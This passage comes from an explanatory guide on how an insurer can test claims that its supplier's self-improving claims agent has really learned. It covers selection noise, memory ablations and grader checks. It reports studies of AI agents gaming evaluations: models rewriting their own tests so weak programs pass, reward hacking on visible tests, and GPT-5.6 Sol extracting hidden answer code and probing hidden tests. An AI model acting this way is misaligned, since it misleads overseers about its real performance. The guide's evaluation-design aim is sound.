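where σ is the standard deviation of the measured gains. It combines s, the spread of the candidates' true effects, with e, the noise in each candidate's score, so that σ² = s² + e². The fraction h² = s² ÷ σ² is the share of the variation that is real. The factor κ is the number of standard deviations by which the best of K random draws typically exceeds the average, 1.03 for four candidates and 1.77 for 16. The full formula also has a term for luck in the old version's score, which averages zero when the selection set is fresh.

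Suppose the supplier's sets of notes really differ by about 2 points, and scoring them on 200 claims adds another 2 points of noise. Then σ is 2.8 and h² is 0.5, so picking the best of 16 overstates the gain by 0.5 × 2.8 × 1.77, or 2.5 points. Noise is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of claims, which gives the following overstatements.

| Claims in the selection set | Best of 4 | Best of 16 |
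|---|---|---|
| 16 | 7.0 points | 12.0 points |
| 50 | 3.7 points | 6.3 points |
| 200 | 1.5 points | 2.5 points |
| 800 | 0.5 points | 0.8 points |

A small selection set and a dozen or so attempts can therefore produce an overstatement of 5 points. The insurer should ask how many versions the supplier tried, including those it threw away, and how many cases it scored them on.

The formula assumes that every decision uses fresh cases, but a keep-if-better loop normally reuses the same ones. Hu and Tang measured what happens in practice when small Qwen models from Alibaba rewrite their own instructions. The tasks were sorting questions into 50 types (TREC), sorting bank customers' messages into 77 types (Banking77), and solving school maths problems (GSM8K). In each round the model saw four of its mistakes and wrote four new instructions, and the loop kept the best if it outscored the current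 one. After 20 rounds, the researchers compared the final score on the selection set with accuracy on 600 held-out items. They wrote down their hypotheses before the first run and ran each setting eight times.

| Task and size of model (billions of weights) | Excess over held-out accuracy, 16 selection items | Excess, 256 items | Real gain, 16 items | Real gain, 256 items |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TREC, 1.5 | 17.3 | 1.4 | 13.7 | 24.2 |
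| TREC, 7 | 16.6 | 1.3 | 14.0 | 20.4 |
| Banking77, 1.5 | 13.2 | 2.7 | −0.6 | −0.5 |
| GSM8K, 1.5 | 19.6 | 4.9 | 1.5 | 3.1 |

The selection-set score exceeded held-out accuracy by 13 to 20 points with 16 items and by 1 to 5 points with 256. On TREC, the loops made large real gains, and larger ones with more items. On Banking77 with 16 items, the selection-set score rose by 12.5 points while held-out accuracy fell slightly. Anyone who saw only the loops' own scores would have thought both tasks were going well.

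These models began with a one-sentence instruction, which is easy to improve. In a follow-up, a newer model started with a competent instruction. Across the four runs planned for each condition, the average reported gains for loops with 16 items were 12.5 points on TREC and 14.1 on Banking77, but the held-out changes were −2.2 and 0.0. For loops with 256 items, the reported gains were 5.4 and 3.3, and the held-out gains were 4.3 and 1.8.

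A stricter acceptance rule in the improvement loop keeps out false improvements, but when the selection set is small it also rejects many real ones. Hu and Tang tried a significance test, a rule that confirmed each winner on the other half of the selection set, and a threshold calibrated on earlier runs. Over whole runs, none of them beat greedy acceptance, which keeps any version that scores better. With 16 items, the calibrated threshold ended 2.1 points below greedy on average and the confirmation rule 1.6 below, though both differences could be chance. The significance test missed 7.4 and 12.3 points of real gain on TREC.

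This doesn't undermine the insurer's own rule, which governs a single decision on fresh claims. But it gives the insurer little reason to dictate how the supplier's loop accepts changes, and the insurer should focus on measuring the result. Even a small independent check helps. Scoring the first and latest instructions on 64 unused items removed the average bias from the loops' reported gains, and with 16 selection items it cut the typical error from 15.5 points to 5.7. An error of that size is still too large to confirm a gain of 3 points.

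### When selection is close to a coin toss

Hu and Tang's loops scored short answers. Scores vary much more from run to run when an agent carries out long tasks, and Zeng and colleagues found that this noise can make selection almost useless. They compared seven methods for improving agents across six models and four benchmarks, in 1,030 independent runs. To examine selection more closely, they generated 100 skills, which are written guides that an agent consults as it works, and tested them on 11 Terminal-Bench tasks. When the agent made one attempt per task with each skill, choosing the skill with the higher score picked the better of two skills 49.7% of the time. Language models that read the full record of each attempt did no better, at 45% to 49%.

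Better skills did exist, but the usual selection rules could not find them. In a related set of 100 skills, the best averaged 8.3 points above the rest over 160 attempts. Much of that lead could be the winner's curse, since the best of 100 identical skills would also finish several points ahead by chance. The researchers therefore simulated a set of equally good skills. Choosing the best skill for each task still scored 3.4 points higher than in the simulation.

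The errors then accumulate. In 16 runs of each of two models, split evenly between two improvement methods, the loops' own scores on Terminal-Bench rose by 6.9 to 9.0 points. When the researchers retested every intermediate version with eight attempts per task instead of one, the changes ranged from −3.2 to +0.4 points. They used the same tasks both times, so unfamiliar test cases cannot explain the difference; the loops had been keeping versions that had scored well by luck.

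Zeng's team studied selection this closely only on Terminal-Bench, where agents are erratic and improvements small. They also found much larger gains on other benchmarks, but many of these came from quirks in the grading. A noisy loop can still find a real change if it is large, as in the first rewrites on TREC. A rising score in a supplier's log is therefore weak evidence, and it is weakest when each version has attempted a few long tasks only once.

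### Repeating the learning in a different order

Testing a frozen copy can show whether this set of notes makes the agent better, but not whether next month's notes will. The agent read 12,000 claims once, in one order, and would probably have written different notes on a second reading.

Zeng and colleagues measure how much an improvement method's results vary between runs by starting it several times from the same agent and comparing the resulting agents. In most cases the standard deviation of the agents' true quality was less than 4 points, but sometimes it was far larger. One method that rewrites an agent's code raised a small model's average score on questions about US Treasury documents from 18.8% to 22.6%, but the standard deviation between runs was 12.3 points, so a supplier that ran it once could report a large gain or a large loss.

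The distinction matters most to a firm choosing between two suppliers' learning methods. Each run of a method produces a new agent, so testing one agent from each supplier on more cases will not show which method is better. In nine papers that introduced or developed such methods, the new method typically scored 3.4 points higher than the strongest competing method. Detecting a difference of that size with 80% power would take 5 to 23 complete runs of each method, depending on the benchmark.

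The order in which an agent gets its tasks can also determine whether it learns anything useful. *On the Fragility of Self-Improving Agents* (Ye, Li and colleagues, 2026), a Salesforce study, tested two methods that let an agent write notes after each task and use them on later ones. On WebArena, a benchmark of 812 jobs on websites, the agent completed 54.8% of tasks without memory. With a method called ReasoningBank, it completed 56.3% in the benchmark's default order, but over three runs that 1.5-point gain could easily be chance (p = 0.23). Across two random task orders, the agent with ReasoningBank averaged 4.5 points below the agent without memory.

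The default order happens to run roughly from easy to hard, so early successes probably gave the agent sound notes to build on. A customer's tasks would not normally come in such a helpful order. On a related benchmark with more visual tasks, however, ReasoningBank did slightly better when the tasks were shuffled. These results are a reason to test the effect of task order, but they don't show that memory fails whenever tasks arrive at random.

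Notes can also magnify the effect of an early accident. When a map website failed to load, the agent estimated the distance with a formula for the shortest line between two points on a globe. The grader sometimes accepted the result, so the agent saved the method and reused it. The earlier in a run the agent saved the method, the more often it relied on it later. Across the study, memory increased the variation between identical runs in 17 of 24 comparisons. On 180 tasks in GitLab, a website for managing software projects, the gap between the best and worst of three runs was 4.4 points without memory and 7.8 with ReasoningBank.

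Ye and colleagues recommend reporting several complete learning runs in random task orders. This matters to the insurer because simple claims close within days and disputed ones can take a year, so if the supplier fed the agent last year's claims by closing date, the easy ones came first. The supplier could clear the memory and have the agent read the same 12,000 claims again in three random orders, and the validators could test each set of notes on sealed claims. Similar gains would give the insurer some reason to expect the next set of notes to help too, though proving that the agent had learned from the past cases takes a different test. If one set raised the agent's score by 6 points and another lowered it by 2, the insurer would have to test every new set before using it.

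## Telling learning from self-confirmation

The new version scored about 3 points higher than the old one on the sealed tests, so the claims agent has very probably improved, but the tests don't show why. The supplier attributes the improvement to learning from 12,000 past cases, and the insurer needs to know whether that is right before it pays for the agent to read more.

Learning here means a lasting change, caused by experience, that improves performance on new cases the system did not choose or grade. Notes saved in memory and new weights can both meet this definition. An agent does not meet it if its advantage disappears when the session ends, if it would have done equally well without the past cases, or if it improves only on claims it has already read, whose answers it may have memorised. If the agent picked the cases or marked the answers itself, a higher score may reflect easier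 cases or more generous marking.

### What else can raise the score

The agent may instead have improved because the supplier gave it a better base model, the general-purpose language model on which it is built. If the supplier switches to a newer model in the same month that it adds notes, the improvement may have nothing to do with the insurer's past claims.

Extra computing time can also look like learning, because an agent that makes more attempts at a task or reasons for longer often scores higher without having learned anything. *When Agents Slow Down* (2026) compared two self-improving methods, which repeatedly propose and evaluate solutions, with Kimi Code, a general coding agent, on a shape-packing puzzle. The self-improving methods led early, but their lead shrank as the budget of tokens (the fragments of text that a model processes) grew. A supplier that ran the comparison only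 on a small budget would have made its method look better than it is.

The third is self-confirmation, where a system's score rises because the system influenced the tests, grades or data, not because it performed better. Cursor's model did this in a small way when it made broken calls on tasks it was likely to fail. Self-confirmation doesn't require an attempt to cheat. An agent that misunderstands a policy exclusion will write a test with the same misunderstanding, and then pass it. A larger selection set reduces the winner's curse, but more tests from the same agent may repeat its mistake.

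### When the agent writes its own tests

In *Self-Authored Verification Is Unreliable in Heuristic Self-Improving Agents* (2026), Guo, Cao and colleagues had language models write programs that play five Atari video games. Each run started with a weak program and a few tests. In each of ten rounds, the model read the program, the tests and their results, and could then rewrite both the program and the tests. The researchers separately tested the final program on 30 hidden games under slightly different conditions, such as the console sometimes repeating the previous move. The models never saw those results.

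In Breakout, where the player bounces a ball to knock out bricks, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 finished with the maximum self-score of 1.00, but its programs averaged only 7.4 points in the hidden games. Random moves score 1.7 and a human player about 30. Across seven models and five games, every final self-score was at least 0.70, yet 15 of the 35 results were worse than random play. Six of the seven models lost at Pong by the largest possible margin.

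Some models never found a good strategy, while others found one and then overwrote it. In one run, a program written by DeepSeek-V4-Flash reached 17.6 points on Breakout, fell to 7.5, recovered to 18.1 and finished at 12.2. The program passed nearly all of its own tests throughout because the model had been changing the tests along with it.

Guo's team tried two obvious remedies. One rule stopped the models from weakening their tests, and another required each program to beat a trivial opponent. Neither rule ensured that the tests checked the right thing, and under either one, four of the six models ended with lower hidden scores than with no rule.

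Their own remedy is the Sealed Exogenous Acceptance Loop, or SEAL. The model keeps its tests for debugging, but a separate program plays the current version and the proposed one through a fixed set of hidden games before deciding which to keep. The design has four conditions:

- Someone other than the agent fixes the games and their settings, so the agent can't choose easy ones.
- The agent sees neither the games nor the scores, so it can't tailor its program to them.
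- It learns only whether the check accepted or rejected its proposal, because a numerical score could become a new target.
- If the proposed version is clearly worse, the current version stays, along with its tests.

With SEAL, GPT-5.5's average on Breakout rose from 7.4 to 15.2, but its self-score was 1.00 both times and so did not reflect the increase. When the researchers used the same check but showed the model the scores, the average was only 8.3.

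These averages are rough because each comes from three runs. ByteDance's Doubao model averaged 35.1 with SEAL, but its best and worst runs were 52 points apart. The main comparison also let some conditions try more proposals than others. In a smaller test with four models and equal numbers of proposals, the average was 7.7 without protection and 15.4 with SEAL. A simpler safeguard, which kept the previous version whenever a proposal failed the agent's own tests, averaged 13.9. Most of the benefit in that test therefore came from protecting a good version from being replaced, which a supplier can do without a sealed check.

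A sealed check can also be wrong. In one run, Guo and colleagues saw the check's score rise from 12.7 to 14.2 while the hidden result fell from 17.6 to 13.8. The experiment shows that a perfect self-score can accompany a poor result, but Atari games are very different from insurance claims, so the insurer can't infer from it how often this happens in its own work.

### The limit on self-checking

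The same paper gives a formula for how well any agent can judge its own changes. Let α be the probability that the agent rejects a harmless change, and β the probability that it accepts a harmful one. Then

α + β ≥ 1 − TV

where TV, the total variation distance, measures how well the agent's evidence separates the two kinds of change. It is the largest difference between the probability of seeing something after a harmless change and the probability of seeing the same thing after a harmful one. In words, the less the two kinds of change differ in what the agent can observe, the more mistakes it must make.

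Suppose that 95% of harmless changes and 75% of harmful ones pass the agent's own tests, and that the agent has no other evidence that helps tell them apart. The total variation distance (TV) is then 0.2. An agent that accepts every change that passes will reject 5% of the harmless changes and accept 75% of the harmful ones, so its two error rates add up to 80%. A stricter rule would accept fewer harmful changes but reject more harmless ones. No rule can bring the total below 80%, so at least one of the error rates must be 40% or more.

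Self-checking can still be useful. An agent can tell for itself whether a program crashes, because it sees quite different evidence when the program crashes than when it runs. Based on the formula, the insurer can ask its supplier what the agent would have seen differently if the change had made it worse. If the supplier can't name anything, the agent's approval is very weak evidence of improvement.

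### When the agent grades its own memory

An agent in live use often stores a case before anyone knows whether its decision was right. A common substitute for the actual outcome is a grade from the agent itself or a similar model. *Memory Reward Inflation in Self-Improving LLM Agents* (Asadolahi, Amini and colleagues, 2026) describes how this can go wrong and calls the problem the Echo Gap. At the insurer, it might happen as follows.

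1. The agent misreads the exclusion for gradual damage and wrongly refuses a claim for a burst pipe.
2. It reviews the decision with the same misreading and grades it as correct.
3. It stores the case in its memory with the high grade.
4. A similar claim arrives. The agent finds the stored case, treats it as a sound precedent and refuses again.
5. It grades that decision as correct too, and now has two precedents.

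If the memory ranks cases by grade, the agent will also find the wrong case more often than it should. Even if the memory ranks them only by similarity, the agent will give that case more weight because of its grade.

Models miss many of their own errors when they grade themselves. On factual questions, Claude Haiku 4.5 marked 31% of its wrong answers as correct, GPT-5.4 marked 41%, and the smaller GPT-5.4-mini marked 54%. These figures can't be used to rank the models, because the method for establishing the true answers varied.

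Asadolahi and colleagues also worked out how the errors build up in an agent that turns plain-English questions into database queries. They estimated that it would get 32% of questions wrong with a clean memory, and that it graded 76% of its wrong answers and 90% of its right ones as correct. If stored mistakes had no effect on later answers, the share of trusted cases that were wrong would be

(0.32 × 0.76) ÷ (0.32 × 0.76 + 0.68 × 0.90) = 28%

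But each 10-point rise in the share of trusted cases in memory that were wrong did add about 3.8 points to the agent's error rate, which put more mistakes into the memory. According to the model, the process settles when 45% of the trusted cases are wrong. The researchers measured 42%. They had estimated the model's inputs from the same experiment, so the match shows that their explanation fits the data but is weaker evidence than a successful forecast would be.

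A second model helps catch these errors only if it makes different mistakes. When GPT-5.4 regraded Claude Haiku's stored answers, it tended to make errors on the same answers that Haiku had overrated, with a correlation of 0.31. Averaging the grades of three GPT-5.4 models didn't help, because they shared many of their errors. When all three agreed, they were right only 21% of the time. A checker that looked up outside documents gave grades that had a correlation of 0.76 with the truth, compared with 0.29 for GPT-5.4, and its errors were almost unrelated to Haiku's.

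The researchers then tested the whole process on 1,534 database questions from a benchmark called BIRD. The agent answered 52.4% correctly without a memory, 54.0% with a memory that it graded itself, and 56.9% when a separate program lowered the grades of suspicious cases. The program could identify these cases without the right answers. It looked for queries that crashed, that returned nothing when the question called for an answer, or that searched for a name missing from the question, which suggested that the agent had copied the name from another case.

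So the self-graded memory helped somewhat despite its errors, and correcting the grades added more than the memory itself had. The extra gain was 1.9 points in one run and 3.9 in the other, on a single benchmark, so its size is uncertain. The insurer should therefore ask who decided and graded the 12,000 cases. Successful appeals and repair invoices would be better evidence than the agent's own assessment, although a wrongful refusal that the customer never challenges will still look correct in the file.

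### Tests that separate learning from the alternatives

Accurate notes don't count as learning unless they lead to better decisions. The basic test is an ablation, which means removing one component to see how much of the gain depends on it. Validators can combine this with a few other tests.

| Test | Result to expect if the agent has learned |
|---|---|
| Remove the notes and keep everything else | The score falls |
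| Replace them with unrelated notes of the same length | The score falls by a similar amount |
| Give both versions the same computing time | The gain remains |
| Try types of claim that the past cases did not include | The score is no lower, and preferably higher |
| Try similar-looking claims to which a note should not apply | No new errors appear |

The replacement test matters because notes also make the prompt longer and change its layout, and either could affect the answers. The comparison should change only what the agent has learned. For example, *Recursive Experiential-Working Memory Evolution for Long-Horizon Agent Harnesses* (2026) compared a neutral starting memory with the learned one, using the same model, tools, tasks and budget. The paper also checked that the memory software made no measurable difference before it had learned anything.

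*Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents* (2026) recommends two further comparisons. One gives the agent the full history of past cases, which shows whether the notes add anything to the raw material. The other gives it a fixed reference source. If the insurer's claims handbook worked as well as the notes, the insurer could use the handbook instead, which is cheaper to maintain and easier to check.

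### Whether agents use what they store

In *Large Language Model Agents Are Not Always Faithful Self-Evolvers*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) ran ablation and replacement tests on four memory systems, using 13 language models and nine benchmarks. Three store full records of earlier successes as well as short lessons drawn from earlier attempts. The fourth, ReasoningBank, stores only lessons. Agents generally relied on the full records. On most tasks, they did much worse when the researchers blanked these records or swapped in records of unrelated work.

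Altering the short lessons had much less effect. The results hardly changed when the researchers scrambled them, replaced them with irrelevant advice or filled the space with meaningless symbols. Removing ReasoningBank's lessons made the agent less successful on all four groups of website tasks, but corrupting them made little difference, so the lessons helped, but apparently for some reason other than their content.

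Zhao and colleagues suggest three explanations. Many lessons are too vague to guide a decision. The models also give more weight to the current task than to stored advice. And on some tasks they already know enough without it. On one set of 100 questions, for example, an agent got 62 right with its memory intact and between 63 and 65 with damaged memories.

The insurer's agent writes short notes, so these results are a reason to doubt the supplier's explanation. They don't settle it, because other systems behave differently. *VibeMemBench* (2026) replaced coding agents' stored experience with a few sentences about dumplings, the weather and a cat on a sofa. None of the three models did better with this text than with no memory, so adding text was not enough to help in that test. The comparison is inexact because the passage and the real records differed in length.

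*Coding Agent Memory Post-training* (2026) describes a case where the content of an agent's notes clearly mattered. The researchers trained agents to save notes in files during long tasks, then copied each run at the point where the agent lost its earlier context and had to rely on the files. Blanking the files lowered the success rate by 14.1 points on average, and substituting files from a different task lowered it by 11.5. These were working notes for a single task, so the experiment shows that an agent can depend on what it has written, but not that it carries lessons from one task to the next.

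A supplier that shows the insurer a folder of sensible notes hasn't shown that its agent reads them. *Delivery, Not Storage* (2026) reports a small evaluation in which coding agents could consult a well-stocked memory but almost never did. The facts reached them reliably only when the surrounding software inserted them at the right moment.

Useful notes may also affect very few cases. In *What Is This Memory Useful For?* (2026), stored memories helped 36.0% of the time on tasks whose answers they contained, but the same memories helped only 6.8% of the time on matched tasks whose answers they lacked. About 85% of all 1,157 pairs of memories and tasks showed no effect. An average over every claim could therefore hide a large benefit on a few. If the supplier expects this, it should name those claims on the form before the test.

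### Whether the lessons carry over

A lesson that is right for one kind of insurance claim can be wrong for a similar-looking one. A note telling the agent to ask for a plumber's report on water damage would help with leaking pipes but cause pointless delay after a storm. In *When Should Agents Remember?*, Tang, Gao and colleagues (2026) test each proposed lesson before the agent stores it, using new cases where it should help, similar-looking cases where it should not apply, and cases the agent already handles well.

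In one run, this procedure kept 104 of 380 proposed lessons. It rejected another 101 that had produced a large enough gain on the cases they were meant for. Those 101 lessons failed on average 22.8% of the cases designed to expose overreach, compared with 1.3% for the lessons it kept. Some gap was inevitable, since the procedure rejects lessons for this kind of failure. The counts are more informative, because about as many useful-looking lessons failed as passed. Testing lessons only on the kind of claim that inspired them would not have revealed these failures.

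*BenchTrace* (Huang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) tested whether agents avoid repeating a mistake. The researchers gave an agent the record of an earlier failure, sometimes followed by records of unrelated work, and then put it in a situation where it could make the same kind of mistake. In text adventure games, an agent without a memory avoided the mistake 30.1% of the time, and the best learning method raised this to 43.1%. Most methods did worse when nine unrelated records followed the relevant one.

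Every learning method also scored below the agent that had learned nothing when the earlier failure came from a different part of the benchmark and the test followed immediately. For one broad class of mistakes, agents avoided a repeat 48.5% of the time when the underlying model had fully understood the original failure, and 37.3% of the time otherwise. These experiments used GPT-4.1 and Qwen3-32B, which are now old, and newer models may diagnose their failures better.

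Lessons can also go out of date. In *TimeSage-EV* (2026), an agent that analysed changing data over many periods created and reused skills mostly early on. *Beyond Endpoint Performance* (2026) copies an agent's memory at several points and tests each copy on held-out tasks, including some where the old rules no longer hold. The insurer could do the same whenever it changes its policy wording.

A better score may also mean that the agent is faster at reaching answers it could already reach. Lu (2026), in *Verification and Self-Improvement in Agentic AI*, distinguishes this from solving problems that were previously out of reach. He compared two ways of searching for repairs to small logic programs. Trying the repairs one by one took 1,094 checks on average, while using the feedback from each failure took about 10. Both methods could solve exactly the same 2,187 problems. Faster work is valuable,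 but a supplier that claims new ability needs different evidence.

### The insurer's ablation

The validators now remove the notes from the new version, change nothing else, and run it on the 1,500 claims from the second sealed test. They can reuse these claims because the supplier has not seen them and the acceptance rule already included this test.

According to the claim form, the notes are the only difference between the two versions. Without them, the new version should score about the same as the old one, 81.0%, but it scores 83.4%. The unchanged copy's score differed by only 0.3 points when the validators ran it twice, so ordinary variation probably doesn't explain the difference. The supplier investigates and finds that, contrary to its written confirmation, the new version had been running on a newer base model.

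| Version | Base model | Learned notes | Correct claims out of 1,500 | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old version | Old | No | 1,215 | 81.0% |
| New version without its notes | New | No | 1,251 | 83.4% |
| New version | New | Yes | 1,260 | 84.0% |

The new base model accounts for 2.4 of the 3 points. The notes account for the other 0.6, calculated as in the earlier paired comparison. Adding them corrects 35 of the 1,500 claims and makes 26 others wrong, a net gain of 9.

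- Share of claims that changed: 61 ÷ 1,500 = 0.0407
- Standard error: √((0.0407 − 0.006²) ÷ 1,500) = 0.0052, or about 0.5 points
- 95% interval: about −0.4 to 1.6 points

The notes may help a little, do nothing or do slight harm. Under the acceptance rule, the insurer will credit the past cases only if removing the notes reduces the new version's 3-point gain by more than half. Removing them reduces it by about a fifth, or 0.6 points, so the test has not established learning. It has not disproved learning either, because the top of the interval for the notes' effect is just over half of the gain. The validators would need about 8,800 claims to have an 80% chance of detecting a true effect of 0.6 points.

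The new version's results with and without the notes differed on 4.1% of claims. When the validators ran the old version twice with nothing changed, its results differed on 4%. The notes therefore seem to have little influence on what the agent decides, although the new version might vary more or less from run to run than the old one.

The notes are also expensive. A gain of 0.6 points would save the insurer £28,800 a year, while consulting the notes costs £72,000. Even at the top of the interval, the saving would be only about £77,000. The new base model without the notes might be the better purchase, but the insurer got that idea from these results, so the supplier would have to submit it as a new claim.

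The supplier could still object that the notes helped the old model. To check, the validators would run the old base model with the notes, the one combination missing from the table. A clear gain would show that the agent had learned something from the 12,000 cases, even if most of it was already built into the new model. It would not justify the cost of the notes in the version the supplier now sells.

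## Checking the tests and the graders

The insurer's 3-point result depends on 1,500 sealed claims and on senior handlers' decisions about them. A comparison can treat both versions equally and still mislead if the claims are unlike the agent's real work, if a model has already seen the answers, or if the answers or the grading are wrong. The validators check for these problems in that order, because checking a grader on the wrong cases would waste time.

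### Whether the cases match the real work

The claim form allows only household claims that closed in the past 12 months. After a dry summer, many subsidence claims are still open, so subsidence makes up 6% of the sealed claims but 12% of the claims now arriving. Of the 90 subsidence claims in the test, 4 went from wrong to right and 10 from right to wrong. Of the other 1,410 claims, 131 went from wrong to right and 80 from right to wrong.

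- Gain on subsidence claims: (4 − 10) ÷ 90 = −6.7 points
- Gain on all other claims: (131 − 80) ÷ 1,410 = 3.6 points
- Gain with the current mix of claims: 0.12 × (−6.7) + 0.88 × 3.6 = 2.4 points

Fourteen changed claims are too few to show that the new version is worse on subsidence. The official result stays at 3.0 points because the form specified the sample in advance. The validators report the 2.4 figure beside it so the board can see how much the result depends on the mix of claims.

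A test can also use the right cases but check too little of the work. *Veritas* (Zhang, Bai and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that handles refunds. Company policy requires it to ask the customer to confirm before it pays and to report back afterwards, but neither duty appears in the task. The insurer's scoring rule similarly covers only the decision to pay, refuse or refer, so a version of the system that stopped telling refused customers how to appeal would lose no marks.

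Such gaps matter more when a loop uses the test to choose its changes. In *Reward Hacking in Self-Improving Code Agents*, agents repeatedly rewrote programs to score better on visible tests, and the researchers then scored the programs on a withheld set of more realistic tasks. On KernelBench, where agents speed up code for graphics processors, 73.8% of the optimisations raised the visible score with no gain on the realistic tasks. On ALE-Bench, where agents design algorithms, 46.8% did. The share of such optimisations rose from 26.4% after 10 steps to 57.8% after 100, so the longer a supplier's loop has run, the more it needs fresh test cases.

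### Whether a model has already seen the answers

Language models learn from large collections of text, which may include the test. The 500 repairs in SWE-bench Verified, for example, come from public projects, and developers often train models on public code. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes a check for signs of this, in which GPT-5 questioned three models, from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, for up to 15 turns about each problem. For some problems, all three could reproduce the original repair or exact details of the problem description. In one case, Google's Gemini 3 Flash produced both when given only the problem's identification number.

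GPT-5.2 also solved 31 problems that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. In one, the hidden tests required a parameter that the problem description did not explicitly ask for. The model's written reasoning shows that it remembered the parameter from the software's release notes. OpenAI found evidence that models do better on problems they have seen, but did not estimate how many points this adds to a score.

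When the old and new versions run on the same base model, both have the same test answers in their training data, so much of the advantage from those answers should cancel out in the comparison. It may not cancel out when the base model changes, as it did in the insurer's case. A newer model has usually been trained on more recent text, which may include more of a public test. An insurer that built its test from published ombudsman decisions would have this problem.

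The sealed claims are private, so the base model has probably never seen them. The agent's notes could still contain some of the answers, because one incident, such as a burst pipe in a block of flats, can lead to several claims. The validators compare dates and addresses and find 30 sealed claims that arose from the same incident as one of the 12,000 cases the agent had read. Without those 30, the gain is 2.9 points, so this kind of leakage explains very little of the gain.

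### Whether the reference answers are right

On SWE-bench Verified, a repair counts as correct only if it passes every hidden test for the problem. OpenAI audited 138 of the 500 problems, chosen because its o3 model had not solved them consistently in 64 attempts. At least six software engineers reviewed each problem, and they found serious faults in about 82 of the 138 (59.4%).

In 35.5% of the audited problems, the tests were too narrow and accepted only one way of writing the fix. One set of tests required a function called "get_annotation", which the problem description didn't mention, so a working fix that used any other name would fail. In another 18.8%, the tests were too wide. One description covered a single bug, but the tests also checked the fixes for two others.

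The 59.4% does not apply to the whole benchmark, because models are more likely to fail problems with unfair tests. The audit shows that at least 82 of the 500 problems, or 16%, are faulty. It was also likely to miss tests that are too lenient, since models tend to pass those. Zhang and colleagues report in *Veritas* that another audit found 26 of the 500 problems with tests that accepted wrong repairs. They also cite an exploit that scored 100% without solving any problems, because the tests ran in an environment that the agent could modify.

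OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement. After a later audit, OpenAI estimated that about 30% of that benchmark's tasks were broken too.

The handlers who wrote the insurer's reference answers can also be wrong. The two handlers agreed on 1,380 of the 1,500 claims, or 92%, and a third settled the rest. The supplier offers to review the answers the new version was marked wrong on and point out any handler errors. The insurer declines, because reviewing only one version's mistakes can only raise that version's score. Instead, another senior handler re-decides all 225 claims that only one version got right, without knowing which version gave which answer. She finds eight wrong reference answers, and correcting them lowers the gain by 0.1 points.

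### Large gains from one sentence

A grader with correct reference answers can still mark a right answer wrong because of how the agent wrote it. To find out why reported gains for some self-improving agents are as large as 10 to 40 points, Zeng and colleagues examined the largest reported gains on twelve benchmarks with three models.

The improved agents had acquired long sets of instructions. For each gain, the researchers looked for the one rule that seemed most responsible and added only that rule, as a single sentence, to the original agent. Across 27 combinations of model and benchmark with a reported gain above 3 points, the added sentence reproduced a median of 90% of the gain. It typically worked by exploiting a quirk in the evaluation. Some graders gave credit for only one answer format, and some methods came with their own version of a benchmark that differed from the official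 one.

Zeng's team then repaired the evaluations, either by restoring the official version or by grading answers on their meaning. The same agents' median gain fell from 17.6 points to 0.8, and rerunning the methods under the repaired evaluations did not bring the gains back. On several benchmarks, the original agent now scored so well that there was little left to improve. Much of the apparent improvement had been credit for things the original agents could already do.

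At the insurer, this would happen if the comparison program recognised "refuse" but not "decline". If the old version wrote "decline" in 5% of its correct decisions, a note telling it to write "refuse" would raise its score by about 4 points without changing any customer's outcome. The change can still be useful, since the payment software may need an exact word, but the insurer could get the same benefit by adding a line to the prompt. The insurer should ask the supplier which single instruction contributes most to the gain, and test the old version with that instruction alone.

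### How to score an answer obtained by cheating

METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, measures a model's 50% time horizon, which is the length of task the model completes half the time, measured by how long a skilled person would need. When METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks, it detected more cheating than in any public model it had tested with the same agent software. METR counts exploiting a bug in the test or using a forbidden method as cheating. In one task, Sol extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. In another, it designed its intermediate submissions to reveal information about the hidden tests.

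The result depends almost entirely on how METR scores these attempts.

| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure, METR's standard method | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave those attempts out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | Over 270 hours | Beyond the range that METR's tasks can measure reliably |

Counting the attempts as failures may underestimate the model's ability, since it might have solved some of the tasks honestly. Leaving them out removes all the data for several of the long tasks that are most useful for measuring a capable model, which is why that interval is so wide. METR does not consider any of the three figures a robust measurement.

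The same choice could reverse a comparison between two versions if one of them cheats more. The insurer's acceptance rule should therefore state in advance how to score an answer that the agent found rather than worked out, for example in a handler's comment left in the claim file by mistake. The insurer also needs to calculate the score itself, outside any system the agent can edit, and compare it with the score the agent reports. *RewardHackingAgents* (Atinafu and Cohen, 2026) did this with small models.

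### Measuring a model grader

Two handlers each spent about 15 minutes on each of the 1,500 claims, or 750 hours in total. For future tests, the supplier offers a model grader that reads the claim file and the agent's decision and marks the decision right or wrong. Before relying on the grader, the insurer needs to know how often it agrees with a source the insurer already trusts.

Wang and Qi (2026), in *Recoverability and Verifier Strength*, ran such a check at the software company Uniphore. An agent attempted 20 airline customer-service tasks four times each, for 80 runs. The trusted reference was mainly a program that checked whether the airline's database ended up in the correct state. A model grader then judged the same runs.

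| | Reference passes the run | Reference fails the run |
|---|---|---|
| Grader passes the run | 30 | 4 |
| Grader fails the run | 8 | 38 |

The grader was right on 68 of the 80 runs, an accuracy of 85%. Accuracy can flatter a useless grader, though. If 90% of an agent's runs are good, a grader that passes everything is 90% accurate. Wang and Qi therefore use the Matthews correlation, which is 1 for perfect agreement with the reference and 0 when the grader's verdicts carry no information. To calculate it, multiply the two kinds of correct verdict, subtract the product of the two kinds of error, and divide by the square root of the product of the four row and column totals:

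(30 × 38 − 4 × 8) ÷ √(34 × 46 × 38 × 42) = 1,108 ÷ 1,580 = 0.70

A grader that passed all 80 runs would make 38 correct passes, 42 wrong passes and no fails of either kind. The numerator of the formula would be 38 × 0 − 42 × 0 = 0. The denominator would also be 0, because the grader failed no runs, and the correlation is then set to 0 by convention. Passing every run gives a correlation of 0 whatever the share of good runs, even on an easy test where most runs are good.

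The 0.70 is much less certain than it would be if the 80 runs were independent. All four wrong passes came from repeated attempts at one task, and the eight wrong fails came from two tasks. Wang and Qi allowed for this by treating each task as a unit, which gave a 95% interval from 0.36 to 1.00. When the insurer checks a grader, it should use many different claims instead of repeated attempts at a few.

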